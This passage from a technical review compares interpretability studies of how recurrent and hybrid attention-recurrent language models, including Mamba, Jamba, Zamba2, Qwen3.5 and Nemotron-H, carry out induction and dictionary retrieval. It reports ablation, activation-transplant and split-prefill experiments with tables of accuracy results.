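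Mohan and colleagues also write that Mamba needs longer contexts than a transformer before induction emerges. They cite the growing size of the hidden state, which does not measure copying. Path-patching results for Mamba-130M suggest that it does not need longer contexts, because layer 17 retrieved B after a single earlier occurrence, and its effect was about as strong at a distance of 8 tokens as at 128.

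The two groups also disagree on how similar Mamba is to transformers overall. Mohan and colleagues report a functional similarity of only 0.23 between circuits in Mamba and in a transformer. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into simpler features, and matched each feature in Pythia-160M to the closest one in Mamba. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in random seed. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of transformer. Pythia shares its training data and tokenizer with Mamba, while Mohan and colleagues used GPT-2 Small. Similar features also do not imply similar circuits, as layer 17 of Mamba-130M illustrates.

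### One layer or two

Arora, Rathi and colleagues found that small Mamba models usually retrieve a value within a single layer, while Bick and colleagues found that large ones retrieve in two steps, as transformers do. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the experimental setup. Arora's team trained models with up to three layers on synthetic tasks, whereas Bick's team studied models trained on natural text and tested them on natural benchmarks. Bick's team suggests that mechanisms in toy models may not carry over to real ones.

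This explanation is incomplete. Mamba-130M is a pretrained model with 24 layers, yet it completes a repeated pair almost entirely within layer 17, so depth and natural training data aren't enough to produce a second step.

A better explanation is that the tasks require carrying information over different distances. A convolution can join the tokens in a repeated pair, but an answer line in a multiple-choice question can be much longer than the convolution's window. Another component, such as a recurrent head in an earlier layer, then has to carry the answer's letter to the end of the line.

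Arora and colleagues' experiments partly support this. On Treecall, where the distance between the two tokens varies, Mamba used two steps without a working convolution but retrieved directly with its usual one, so a varying distance does not always lead to two steps. The multiple-choice task also requires a different kind of match, because a model answering an MMLU question has to match an answer line with its own knowledge, whereas in associative recall it matches a token it has already seen.

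Arora and colleagues transplanted vectors between layers, which shows where the information was, while Bick and colleagues switched off and masked heads, which shows that two steps are enough to produce the answer. The intact models may also use a shorter route. The state-space models scored 36% to 42% with half of the mechanism missing, which suggests that they do.

A direct test, which nobody has published, would run a single pretrained model, such as Falcon-Mamba, on dictionaries with short and long entries. If the model retrieves in two steps, transplanting a vector from the end of one line to the end of another, between the gather and aggregate layers, should change the answer accordingly. If short entries need only one layer, the same transplant should affect them much less.

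These studies also leave gaps in the coverage of newer recurrent layers. The only Mamba-2 models they include are the Llamba models, which were distilled from a transformer, and none includes a pretrained DeltaNet. If Mamba's one-position delay arises because keys, values and queries share one convolution, the delay should be weaker or absent in a Mamba-2 model trained from scratch, which has a separate convolution for each.

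## Removing and restoring attention heads in hybrids

A hybrid model could copy using only its attention layers, by retrieving from the state of its recurrent layers, or by having each type of layer perform one step. Most researchers have investigated this by switching off attention in a trained hybrid and recording what fails. A few have instead added attention heads to a recurrent model.

### Induction-like heads in Jamba

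*Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) is an early report of induction heads in a hybrid. It compared a transformer, a pure Mamba model and a hybrid, each with 1.3 billion parameters. One test gave the models a few film reviews labeled "Positive" or "Negative" and a new review to label. The hybrid scored 90.9%, the transformer 84.1% and Mamba 48.8%. Mamba often answered with phrases like "Very Good" or "3/10", so it had failed to pick up the format from the examples.

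In the hybrid, Lieber and colleagues found 12 heads, spread over all three attention layers, that attended from the final colon to the labels of the earlier reviews. An induction head would do this, because each earlier label also follows a colon, but so would a head that attends to any word that looks like a label. Lieber and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal, and they did not switch the heads off.

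The example head is in the first attention layer, with only Mamba layers below it. If it does find a label by the colon that precedes it, the Mamba layers must have performed the previous-token step.

### Nine heads in Zamba2

Bick and colleagues tested whether attention performs the second step of gather-and-aggregate, in which a head at the end of the prompt picks the matching summary. They used Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. They selected nine heads that were especially important for MMLU and set the last row of each head's attention map to zero. The heads could still move information between earlier positions, but not to the final token, where the model answers.

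MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, not far above guessing. Scores on general knowledge tests stayed at about 70%, so the intervention had not damaged the model overall. This is good evidence that Zamba2 needs attention for the second step. It does not show that attention alone is enough, because Bick and colleagues left all the Mamba-2 layers running and did not disable any Mamba-2 heads for comparison.

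The result also depends on which heads one disables. Bick and colleagues repeated their Llama experiment on Zamba2, switching off the attention heads that ranked highest on dictionary lookup. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Heads switched off | MMLU | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Facts in web pages (SWDE) | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.1 | 60.5 | 91.7 | 70.6 |
| 10 | 63.0 | 40.1 | 80.0 | 68.7 |
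| 30 | 54.0 | 18.4 | 43.7 | 67.3 |
| 60 | 36.2 | 7.2 | 39.6 | 66.5 |

Removing sixty heads from this ranking lowered the MMLU score about as much as removing the nine heads selected for MMLU. Removing the first ten lowered the mathematics score by a third but hardly affected MMLU. Zamba2 therefore seems to use partly different heads for different kinds of retrieval, and which heads count as a hybrid's retrieval heads may depend on the test used to identify them.

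### Needle tests in RecurrentGemma and Jamba-Mini

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model must find one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. Zani, Michalak and Abreu ran such a test on RecurrentGemma-2B, a hybrid from Google, in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*. With all attention heads turned off, the model never found the sentence, though the quality of its text declined only modestly. Keeping two of the ten heads in each attention layer nearly preserved its original performance.

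Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, also repeated the experiment with RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. They hid a sentence recommending eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park among essays by Paul Graham. All three models scored 0% without attention, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question, a technique that helps pure recurrent models. Jamba-Mini's retrieval remained nearly perfect when 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer were kept.

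The method selects heads while the model is running, keeping those whose attention is most concentrated on a few tokens. The active heads can therefore change from one token to the next, so the 15% figure does not mean that a fixed set of heads does the retrieval. In most of the tests, Michalak and Abreu removed heads only while the model wrote its answer, after it had processed the prompt with all of them. The threshold is approximate, since the paper places Jamba-Mini's collapse at six heads per layer in one passage and four in another.

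Michalak and Abreu also tested Jamba-Mini on broader benchmarks. On MMLU, it lost about 6 points with five attention heads per layer and about 42 with none. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tests, it lost 9.1 points with five heads and 6.6 with none. Attention matters much more for MMLU, where the model has to find the right letter in the prompt. The GLUE result suggests that concentrated attention is an imperfect sign of a useful head, because keeping the selected heads was slightly worse than keeping none.

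### Local attention changes the test

Jamba-Mini's attention covers the whole prompt, but each attention layer in RecurrentGemma covers only the last 2,048 tokens. The prompts had up to 4,096 tokens. If their lengths and the needle positions were evenly spaced, roughly four fifths of the needles were within the last 2,048 tokens. For those prompts, local attention works much like full attention. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest that some of their hybrids with local attention did well on short texts for the same reason.

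Information from a needle farther back can reach the answer only through a recurrent layer or through several attention layers that each move it part of the way. Attention may be necessary for retrieval even if a recurrent layer carries the information most of the way. A score of zero without attention therefore does not show that RecurrentGemma's recurrent layers contribute nothing, although Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

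Their further tests on RecurrentGemma-2B suggest a division of labor. They changed the attention weights separately during prompt processing and answer generation.

| Attention while processing the prompt | Attention while writing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 50.3% |
| None | Normal | 68.8% |
| Normal | Only to the needle | 85.7% |
| Only to the needle | Only to the needle | 18.2% |
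| Normal | To everything except the needle | 3.7% |
| Normal | Only to the needle, with equal weights | 3.7% |

The model did better than usual when attention was off while it processed the prompt. No attention head could have attached one token to the next during that stage, so whatever the heads later matched in the stored keys came from the recurrent layers and the parts of the network that treat each position separately. This is what one would expect if the recurrent layers prepared the keys and attention performed the match.

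The last row of the table is also consistent with an induction mechanism. The heads have to attend to a particular token within the needle, since spreading the same attention evenly over the needle ruins the answer. Michalak and Abreu found that, at the start of the answer, the attention weights have a large peak on the token that the model has to write next. They did not check whether the peak moves along the needle word by word as the model writes the answer, as it would with an induction head.

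### Dropping one memory

Turning off attention heads disrupts everything those heads do, including how they process the question itself. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, use a cleaner intervention called split-prefill. They run a hybrid on a context, such as a small dictionary, and then save the attention layers' keys and values and the recurrent layers' states, including the last inputs to the short convolutions. They then run the model on a question with both the saved keys and values and the saved recurrent states, or with only one of the two. All layers process the question normally, so the conditions differ only in what the model carries over from the context.

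The experiments covered nine hybrids. In one task, the model had to return a value from a dictionary with 15 to 30 entries. In another, the context contained an instruction to answer only in a certain language, and the question was in English. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the hybrids.

| Model | Dictionary: both memories | Attention only | Recurrent only | Language: both memories | Attention only | Recurrent only |
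|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 89 | 0 | 97 | 1 | 70 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 100 | 64 | 0 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 100 | 85 | 0 | 96 | 25 | 41 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 99 | 94 | 0 | 94 | 0 | 77 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 99 | 99 | 0 | 97 | 1 | 72 |
| Jamba2-3B | 59 | 77 | 0 | 63 | 7 | 55 |

Without the attention memory, none of the nine models ever returned the right dictionary value. Retrieval failed even with very short dictionaries and lists, so lack of space in the recurrent state cannot be the reason. The models relied mainly on the recurrent memory to follow the language instruction. With only the attention memory, Qwen3.5-9B could name the requested language in 90% of cases but almost never answered in it.

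A technical fault could easily produce the same zeros. Afendulev and colleagues found that many public implementations of hybrid layers silently ignore a restored recurrent state when they process several tokens at once. The model then has no context, and an experimenter could mistake its failure for evidence about recurrent memory. They therefore checked that restoring the state changed each model's output.

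A more serious concern is that a hybrid never has one full memory and one empty one in normal use, so some of the failure may come from the unfamiliar combination. Afendulev and colleagues therefore combined memories from two complete contexts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction. When Qwen3.5-4B received the attention memory of one context and the recurrent memory of the other, it always gave the dictionary value from the first and answered in the language of the second. Falcon-H1-34B also always took the value from the attention memory, but it often failed to answer in the second context's language, so it got both right in only about 72% of cases.

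The recurrent memory does hold some information about the words in the context. In another test, the models were given a list of words and asked whether a particular word was in it. With the recurrent memory alone, Qwen3.5-4B answered yes for 98% of the words in the list and 10% of unrelated words that were absent from it. But it also answered yes for 87% of absent words that were closely associated with the list, such as "sleep" after "bed, rest, pillow, dream". The recurrent memory apparently preserved the general meaning of the list better than its exact words.

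Split-prefill cannot rule out a role for recurrent layers in retrieval, because the saved keys and values come from a normal run in which recurrent layers processed the context alongside attention. If a recurrent layer added each dictionary key to the position of its value, that information would already be in the attention memory when the experimenters dropped the recurrent state. The test therefore identifies which memory supplies the value at the end, but not which layers performed the first step of the induction circuit.

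### What a failure after removal can show

Switching off a component can show that a trained model needs it for a task, but not that the component performs the task alone. A hybrid that fails without attention may also fail without some of its recurrent layers.

A drop in accuracy can also be a sign of general damage. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed the six attention layers from the 24-layer Qwen3.5-0.8B, and its average score on five benchmarks fell to 21.0%. When they removed six layers at random, it fell to 20.6%. The large loss on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of what attention does. Similarly, in hybrids that Lee, Yu and colleagues trained themselves, removing the first block cut recall by up to 90%. This could happen even if that block does no retrieval, because all later layers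 depend on its output.

The Zamba2 experiments and the dictionary test are more informative than this because the models kept other abilities. Zamba2 kept its general knowledge, and the hybrids in the dictionary test could still follow a language instruction even when they could not retrieve a value.

A hybrid has attention available throughout training, so training puts little pressure on its recurrent layers to learn to retrieve exact values by themselves. Their failure when attention is removed therefore does not show what they could have learned if trained without it. Pure Mamba models of similar size do retrieve some values from their state, though less reliably than transformers.

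Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, tested how much training matters, using a method much like split-prefill on questions about long texts. The original Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% correctly with both memories, 20.2% when only attention could carry information from the text to the question, and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. Ordinary fine-tuning on such questions raised the first two scores to 34.6% and 25.0% but barely changed the third, which was 5.0%.

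They then added a second training objective that hid the earlier text from the attention layers, so the model had to answer from its recurrent state. This substantially improved accuracy when the model used the recurrent state alone. When it could use both attention and the recurrent state, accuracy was 3.9 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Part of the weakness that ablation reveals therefore comes from training, and a hybrid with the same architecture can learn to rely more on its recurrent layers.

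### Moving a Llama head into a recurrent model

Adding a component avoids some of these problems, because general damage rarely improves a model at a particular task. Bick and colleagues built a recurrent copy of Llama-3.1-8B for this purpose. They trained each Mamba-2 layer separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding Llama layer, then assembled the layers without training them together. The copy scored 64% on general knowledge, compared with Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%.

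They then put Llama's original layers back into the copy, one at a time. Most replacements had little effect on the MMLU score or lowered it. Restoring layer 17, which contains Llama's main aggregate head, raised the score to 50%. Restoring only that head raised it to 44%, and adding a second aggregate head from the same layer brought it to 50%.

Restoring layer 16, which contains the main gather head, brought no comparable gain. The Mamba-2 version of that layer, or some other recurrent layer, apparently gathered each answer line well enough for Llama's aggregate heads to use. As in RecurrentGemma, the final match seems to benefit most from attention.

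Bick and colleagues take the result as a sign that recurrent layers struggle to perform the aggregate step. However, the copy makes this step look harder than it is, because its layers were never trained together. Llamba-8B, which has the same recurrent design but was trained jointly, scores 60.7% on MMLU without any attention, so joint training closes more of the gap than the restored layer does. The swap shows where a layer-by-layer imitation of Llama is weakest, but recurrent layers may be able to learn more than that imitation did.

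### Hard-wired induction heads

A Llama head brings along everything it learned in training, so its success does not reveal which operation the recurrent model lacked. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, inserted heads that can do only one thing. They compare the last $n$ tokens with every earlier run of $n$ tokens and attend equally to each token that followed a match:

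$$A^{(n)}_{ij} \propto \mathbf{1}\left[\,x_{i-k} = x_{j-k-1} \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,n-1\,\right], \qquad j < i .$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $A^{(n)}_{ij}$ is the weight of position $j$ for position $i$. With $n=1$, the head behaves exactly like an induction head. It needs no previous-token head because the rule compares the tokens themselves. The model learns only how to transform what the head retrieves.

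Akyürek and colleagues got the idea from transformers they had trained on an artificial task. Each text contains strings from a new, randomly generated language, and the model must infer from them which symbols can come next. In one eight-layer transformer, heads in the second and third layers attended to the previous token, and a head in the fifth layer attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols.

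They then added fixed heads to two recurrent models, GLA and RetNet (a form of linear attention with a constant decay). The table shows accuracy in percent. A transformer without fixed heads scored 92.6%.

| Length of the runs that the added heads match | RetNet | GLA |
|---|---|---|
| No added heads | 80.0 | 52.6 |
| 1 | 81.4 | 81.9 |
| 1 and 2 | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 94.0 | 94.6 |

Adding an ordinary induction head to GLA closed most of its gap to the transformer, but RetNet improved little without the two-token version. These results are strong evidence that the recurrent models lacked a way to look up what followed earlier matches. They don't show whether the models could have learned one with more training.

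The heads also helped on ordinary text, in both recurrent models and a transformer. In models with 340 million parameters, they reduced perplexity from 16.55 to 15.86 for RetNet, from 15.65 to 15.24 for GLA, and from 16.96 to 15.82 for the transformer. The transformer gained the most even though it could form induction heads by itself, perhaps because it had trained on only 7 billion tokens.

Akyürek and colleagues point out that the fixed heads do not have to keep the whole text, since a search tree of past token runs is enough. The tree takes less memory but still grows whenever the text contains a new run. The models with added heads therefore no longer have a fixed-size memory, so their success is compatible with the counting argument.

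### Ten heads out of 512

If a few attention heads do most of the retrieval, a hybrid might need only those. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, tested this with Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads. They switched off each head in turn, ranked the heads by the effect on dictionary lookup, and kept the top few. They replaced the others with recurrent heads based on Mamba-2 and trained the hybrid to imitate the original model. In the table below, the last column gives the hybrid's average score on five retrieval-heavy tests as a share of Llama's, and the other columns give accuracy in percent on three of those tests.

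| Attention heads kept | Dictionary lookup | Facts in web pages | School mathematics | Share of Llama's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 25.1 | 49.2% |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 88.3% |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 34.4 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 34.0 | 95.8% |
| 512 | 99.4 | 75.3 | 35.8 | 98.2% |

Ten heads, or 2% of the total, recovered 95% of Llama's score. A hybrid based on Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 96.4% with ten of 336 heads. General knowledge scores were about the same with and without attention.

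The average slightly overstates the method's performance because it includes the dictionary task that Bick and colleagues used to choose the heads. On the other four tests, the Llama hybrid still rose from 66% of the original score with no attention heads to 93% with ten.

The choice of heads matters. Hybrids that kept four complete attention layers, with 128 heads, reached between 89% and 98% of Llama's score, depending on which layers they kept. The paper does not report results for ten randomly chosen heads, which would have been a more direct comparison.

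Bick and colleagues also shrank the recurrent state in a model with 20 attention heads, reasoning that the state can be smaller once attention handles retrieval. Cutting it from 64 to 8 numbers per channel lowered the model's score from 95.8% to 90.0% of Llama's and its dictionary accuracy from 99.3% to 90.0%. With 4 numbers per channel, dictionary accuracy fell to 72.6%. Bick and colleagues describe the loss from the eightfold cut as limited. Their estimate of the memory savings assumes ten heads and the smaller state, but they do not report accuracy for that combination.

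Shrinking the recurrent state reduced dictionary lookup accuracy, which suggests that the attention heads do not do all the retrieval. General knowledge scores did not fall, so the loss is unlikely to come from overall damage to the model. Switching off single heads in the hybrid with 20 attention heads gave more direct evidence. Eleven of the attention heads and five of the 492 recurrent heads were critical, meaning that dictionary accuracy fell below 70% when any one of them was removed. Removing one recurrent head in layer 9 reduced accuracy to 1.6%, almost as low as removing the most important attention head. Such a head may prepare the keys that attention matches, or it may retrieve values itself. *The Key Handoff* (2026) found that recurrent layers after the last attention layer can retrieve values.

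## What recurrent layers contribute to retrieval in hybrids

Switching off a recurrent head can show that a hybrid needs it for dictionary lookup, but not what the head contributes. The head might carry the key from the question, prepare the stored entries, or hold the value. Two studies from late 2026 tried to distinguish these possibilities by transplanting activations in pretrained hybrids.

### What a transplant can show

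Suppose a hybrid reads a dictionary containing "mango=wood" and "cherry=steel" and has to give the value of mango. Removing a layer to test its role in this retrieval can overstate that role, since later layers may need its output for other reasons, or understate it, since another layer may take over.

A transplant leaves every layer running. The experimenter asks the model about cherry, saves one layer's output, and inserts it while the model processes the question about mango. If the model then outputs "steel", the answer for cherry, the inserted output determined which entry the model looked up, since general damage is unlikely to produce this particular wrong answer. The inserted output also comes from a normal run of the same model, whereas removing a layer puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself.

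### Finding the reader in Qwen3.5

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) used both methods on dictionaries of eight pairs. They studied two sizes of Qwen3.5, whose recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet, and two sizes of IBM's Granite 4.0, whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2. Each prompt included the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the model had to supply only the value. In the basic format, all four models got at least 99% of the prompts right.

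Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, numbered from 0, in a repeating pattern of three recurrent layers and one attention layer. Zeng and colleagues call each group of consecutive recurrent layers a block. They first cut off the model after a given layer and compared its scores for the eight values in the dictionary. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the full model's accuracy, accuracy stayed at 0 until they included attention layer 19, which raised it to 0.67. They call this layer the reader.

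They then tested each block in two ways. In the removal test, they set the outputs of the block's recurrent layers to zero at every position and left the MLPs in place. In the transplantation test, they replaced the block's output at the final position with its output from a prompt that had the same dictionary but a different key to look up.

| Block in Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention to the right entry after removal | Answers redirected by a transplant |
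|---|---|---|---|
| Encode (layers 0–2) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Address (layers 16–18) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

In the intact model, the reader gave 0.83 of its attention to the right entry. Removing the Address block, which comes just before the reader, broke this lookup but did not lower accuracy. Attention layers 23 and 27 recovered the value, although the model's preference for it over an alternative fell by about half. Measuring only accuracy would have wrongly suggested that the block did not matter.

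The transplant suggested the opposite, because the model answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. The rate was 97% when the dictionary was a bulleted list and 98% when each entry gave the value before the key. No other block redirected the answer this way.

Smaller models have less backup. Removing the Address block cut accuracy to 0.13 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0.00 in Granite 4.0-1B.

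### What the Encode block does

The information needed to retrieve a word is already in that word's input vector before the Encode block processes it. Zeng and colleagues tested this block, which looks like a candidate for the previous-token step because it comes first and retrieval fails without it. They changed an entry such as "apple=red" to "apple=yellow", then gave the position of "yellow" the block's output for "red". The model answered "red" in 98% of cases. When they restored the input vector for "red" instead, the model answered "red" in every case.

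They then replaced the whole block with a linear map that processes each token separately. Dictionary accuracy stayed at 1.00, while perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. The original block matters for language in general, but for this task it only has to put each token into a form that later layers can use.

This shows that the Encode block is not needed to attach keys to values. Zeng and colleagues compare the block to the gathering step of gather-and-aggregate, but their replacement for it can't gather anything. The model must therefore be able to connect "mango" with "wood" later in the network.

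### The Address block sets the query

Attention finds an entry by matching a query at the final position with keys at earlier positions, and the Address block could affect either. Zeng and colleagues tested each effect separately by running the model with and without the block, then combining the query from one run with the keys from the other. In the intact model, the reader gave the right entry about 230 times as much attention as a typical other entry. When only the query came from the run without the block, the ratio fell to about 4, and the reader favored the right entry in about half of the prompts. When only the keys came from that run, the ratio was still about 120, and the reader always favored the right entry.

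The Address block therefore mainly builds the query. The experiment provides little evidence about how the other recurrent blocks affect the keys, because the researchers recomputed the keys with only the Address block missing.

The information comes from the Address block's recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts up to the second-last token, copied the states of the three Address layers from one to the other, and then let the model process the receiving prompt's last token. This redirected 99% of answers. Copying the states of the Encode block, copying those of the block before the Address block, and replacing the Address block's input at the last position each redirected none. Because both prompts had the same dictionary, their states differed only in what they retained from the question and the start of the answer.

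In these prompts, the queried key appears only a few tokens before the final position, so the recurrent state has to retain it only briefly. Retaining it is still necessary because the prompt's last token isn't the key and provides nothing to match.

### Moving the block between architectures

Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 have different recurrent layers and were trained separately, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether the Address block of one would work in the other. They fitted linear maps to translate between the models' internal vectors, without changing either model's weights. Transplanted outputs from one family redirected the other's answers in 83% to 99% of cases, compared with 92% to 100% for transplants within a single model.

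Next, they replaced the whole block, so that the foreign layers had to process the prompt themselves. The table shows accuracy.

| Address block from | Placed in | Intact | Block removed | Block replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0-1B | at least 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0-1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | at least 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0-7B | at least 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
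| Granite 4.0-7B | Qwen3.5-9B, cut off after layer 19 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

The first three replacements restored almost all of the lost accuracy. A linear map in place of the block never scored above 0.30, so the translation between models was not enough on its own to restore the accuracy.

The last replacement, from Granite 4.0-7B, recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Granite has two Address blocks, each with its own reader. Fitting both in place of Qwen's single block meant running them one after the other, without the attention layer that normally separates them. Either block alone scored no better than removing Qwen's block. This mismatch may explain the poor result, but the evidence for a transferable computation therefore comes mainly from models with a compatible layout.

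### Several blocks in larger models

The arrangement changes with size. The table gives averages over the three prompt formats for six Qwen3.5 models.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by a transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

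In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one block guides three readers, because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, different blocks guide different readers, and no single block can redirect the answer. Size isn't the only factor, since Granite 4.0-7B already has two Address blocks, and the 35B-A3B model, which activates only 3 billion parameters per token, depends on its Address blocks far more than the 27B model does.

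These cases show that an experimenter can easily miss a mechanism by changing one component at a time. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting any single layer of the Address block redirected no answers, but transplanting all three layers together redirected 99%. In Granite 4.0-7B, transplanting the first Address block alone redirected at most 6% of answers, while transplanting both blocks redirected at least 90%.

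Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse the problem mathematically. If component A feeds component B, changing A makes B recompute, while changing B leaves A unchanged, so neither experiment shows what happens when A changes and B takes a value that doesn't follow from A. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, including Qwen3.5-9B, changing both components gave over ten times as strong a signal of the interaction the researchers had predicted. The missed interactions can be small, though. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by only about 2.6%.

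### A key that the question does not mention

*The Key Handoff*, by Kaan Kale, Oguzhan Baser and Sriram Vishwanath, studies questions where the model has to find the key first, whereas the dictionary questions include it. If a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, answering "Where is the ball?" takes two lookups, and the question doesn't mention Alice, the key for the second lookup.

They transplant the vector at the final position from one story, the donor, into another, the recipient. The stories are arranged so that each kind of information in the transplanted vector would favor a different place. The donor's question is about Alice's ball, and the 14th of its 17 facts is that Alice is in the office. The recipient's question is about a pen that is in the bedroom. In the recipient, Alice is in the garden, Carol is in the hall, and the 14th fact is that Bob is in the kitchen.

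| What the vector supplies | Place that should gain |
|---|---|
| The donor's finished answer | Office |
| The key "Alice" | Garden |
| The position of the donor's fact | Kitchen |
| None of these | Hall |

The hall is the baseline, because a transplant can raise or lower every place's score at once. Across the stories, the researchers varied the key and the position independently and rotated the places, so that a general preference for one place can't be mistaken for a lookup.

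This design shows whether the model finds an entry by word or by position, which the dictionary transplants leave open. Zeng and colleagues always used the same dictionary in both prompts, so their Address block could have supplied either "look for mango" or "look at the fourth entry".

### Attention turns the key into an answer

Kale and colleagues repeated the transplant at the input of every layer in twelve models: five hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, two that run both side by side in each layer, and five transformers. Transplants into later layers increasingly favored the garden, up to a certain layer. Past that layer, the office gained instead. In every model, the key's influence peaked just before the layer that did the most to convert the key into the donor's answer. In the five alternating hybrids, that layer was always an attention layer. Attention accounted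 for 95% of the conversion in Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA model with only four attention layers.

The key had the most influence in the alternating hybrids, but position also mattered. In Nemotron-H-8B, the transplant multiplied the odds of the garden over the hall by about 3.1 and the odds of the kitchen over the hall by about 1.4. When key and position indicated different places, the key's place ranked first among seven candidates in only 28% to 39% of cases across three hybrids, compared with 14% by chance. Two Qwen2.5 transformers relied on position at least as much as on the key. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) also argues that language models combine different ways of finding related words, including by position and by the queried word itself.

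Most of the lookup happens in a few heads. In Nemotron-H-8B, Kale and colleagues reproduced nearly the whole effect by changing the outputs of eight heads in attention layer 40. Holding all 32 heads in that layer at their original outputs removed the effect. Inserting the heads' outputs from the donor story did not preserve it, so the heads were finding Alice in the recipient's facts rather than passing on an earlier result.

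### How recurrent layers carry Alice forward

To test where the key comes from, the researchers compared two donors that differed only in whether the ball led to Alice or to Bob. They ran the Alice version but replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from the Bob version. They then transplanted the resulting vector into the recipient and measured both lookups, each as a percentage of its normal strength. For comparison, they repeated the test with recurrent layers that had contributed little to the key.

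| Model | Alice's lookup left | Bob's lookup created | Alice's left, comparison layers | Bob's created, comparison layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 10% | 31% | 72% | 26% |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 8% | 17% | 99% | 2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 30% | 51% | 100% | 2% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 70% | 39% | 98% | 0% |

The selected layers clearly matter for finding Alice, especially in the first three models. Their outputs are less effective at installing Bob, and in Nemotron-H-8B the comparison layers were almost as effective. The experiment is therefore better evidence that attention depends on these recurrent outputs than that they contain the whole key.

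Attention probably also performs the first lookup, from the ball to Alice. Kale and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to identify the key from the model's internal vectors. In all five alternating hybrids, the classifier's accuracy rose most across an attention layer, a result that would occur by chance about once in 3,000 times. This evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with a "key handoff", in which attention finds Alice, recurrent layers carry her name forward, and attention uses it to find the garden.

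Nemotron-3-Nano-30B can repeat the last two steps. After attention layer 33 uses the key, recurrent layer 37 partly restores it and attention layer 42 uses it again. With the key weakened before layer 33, replacing layer 37's output removed 64% of the lookup that remained at layer 42, and putting the original output back recovered 57% of that loss.

### Rewriting the memory after the last attention layer

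Most of these hybrids end with a few recurrent layers. Any lookup in those layers has to use the recurrent memory, because no attention layer follows. To test for such a lookup, Kale and colleagues gave the model a story that put Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and asked for the location of Alice's ball. At the final token, they replaced the memory of every recurrent layer after the last attention layer with its memory from another version of the story.

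Alice and Bob had traded places in one version but not in the control. The question in both versions was about Carol's cup, which was in the hall. If the last layers look up Alice in their own memory, the exchange should favor the kitchen over the garden. Copying a finished answer from the memory can't explain such a difference, because the answer is the same in both versions.

| Model | Recurrent layers after the last attention layer | Normal accuracy | Change in the kitchen's odds against the garden |
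|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | 68–71% | × 2.7 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | 78–83% | × 1.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | 86–88% | × 1.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 4 | 84–87% | × 1.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 4 | 86–93% | × 1.0 |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | 94–96% | × 1.0 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | 68–70% | × 1.0 |

In four of the seven hybrids, the altered memory moved the answer toward the kitchen. Swapping two places unrelated to the question changed the odds in Nemotron-H-8B by a factor of only 1.06. A further test on two models used facts rearranged so that key and position predicted different places. The place predicted by the key gained more, by factors of 1.9 and 1.4.

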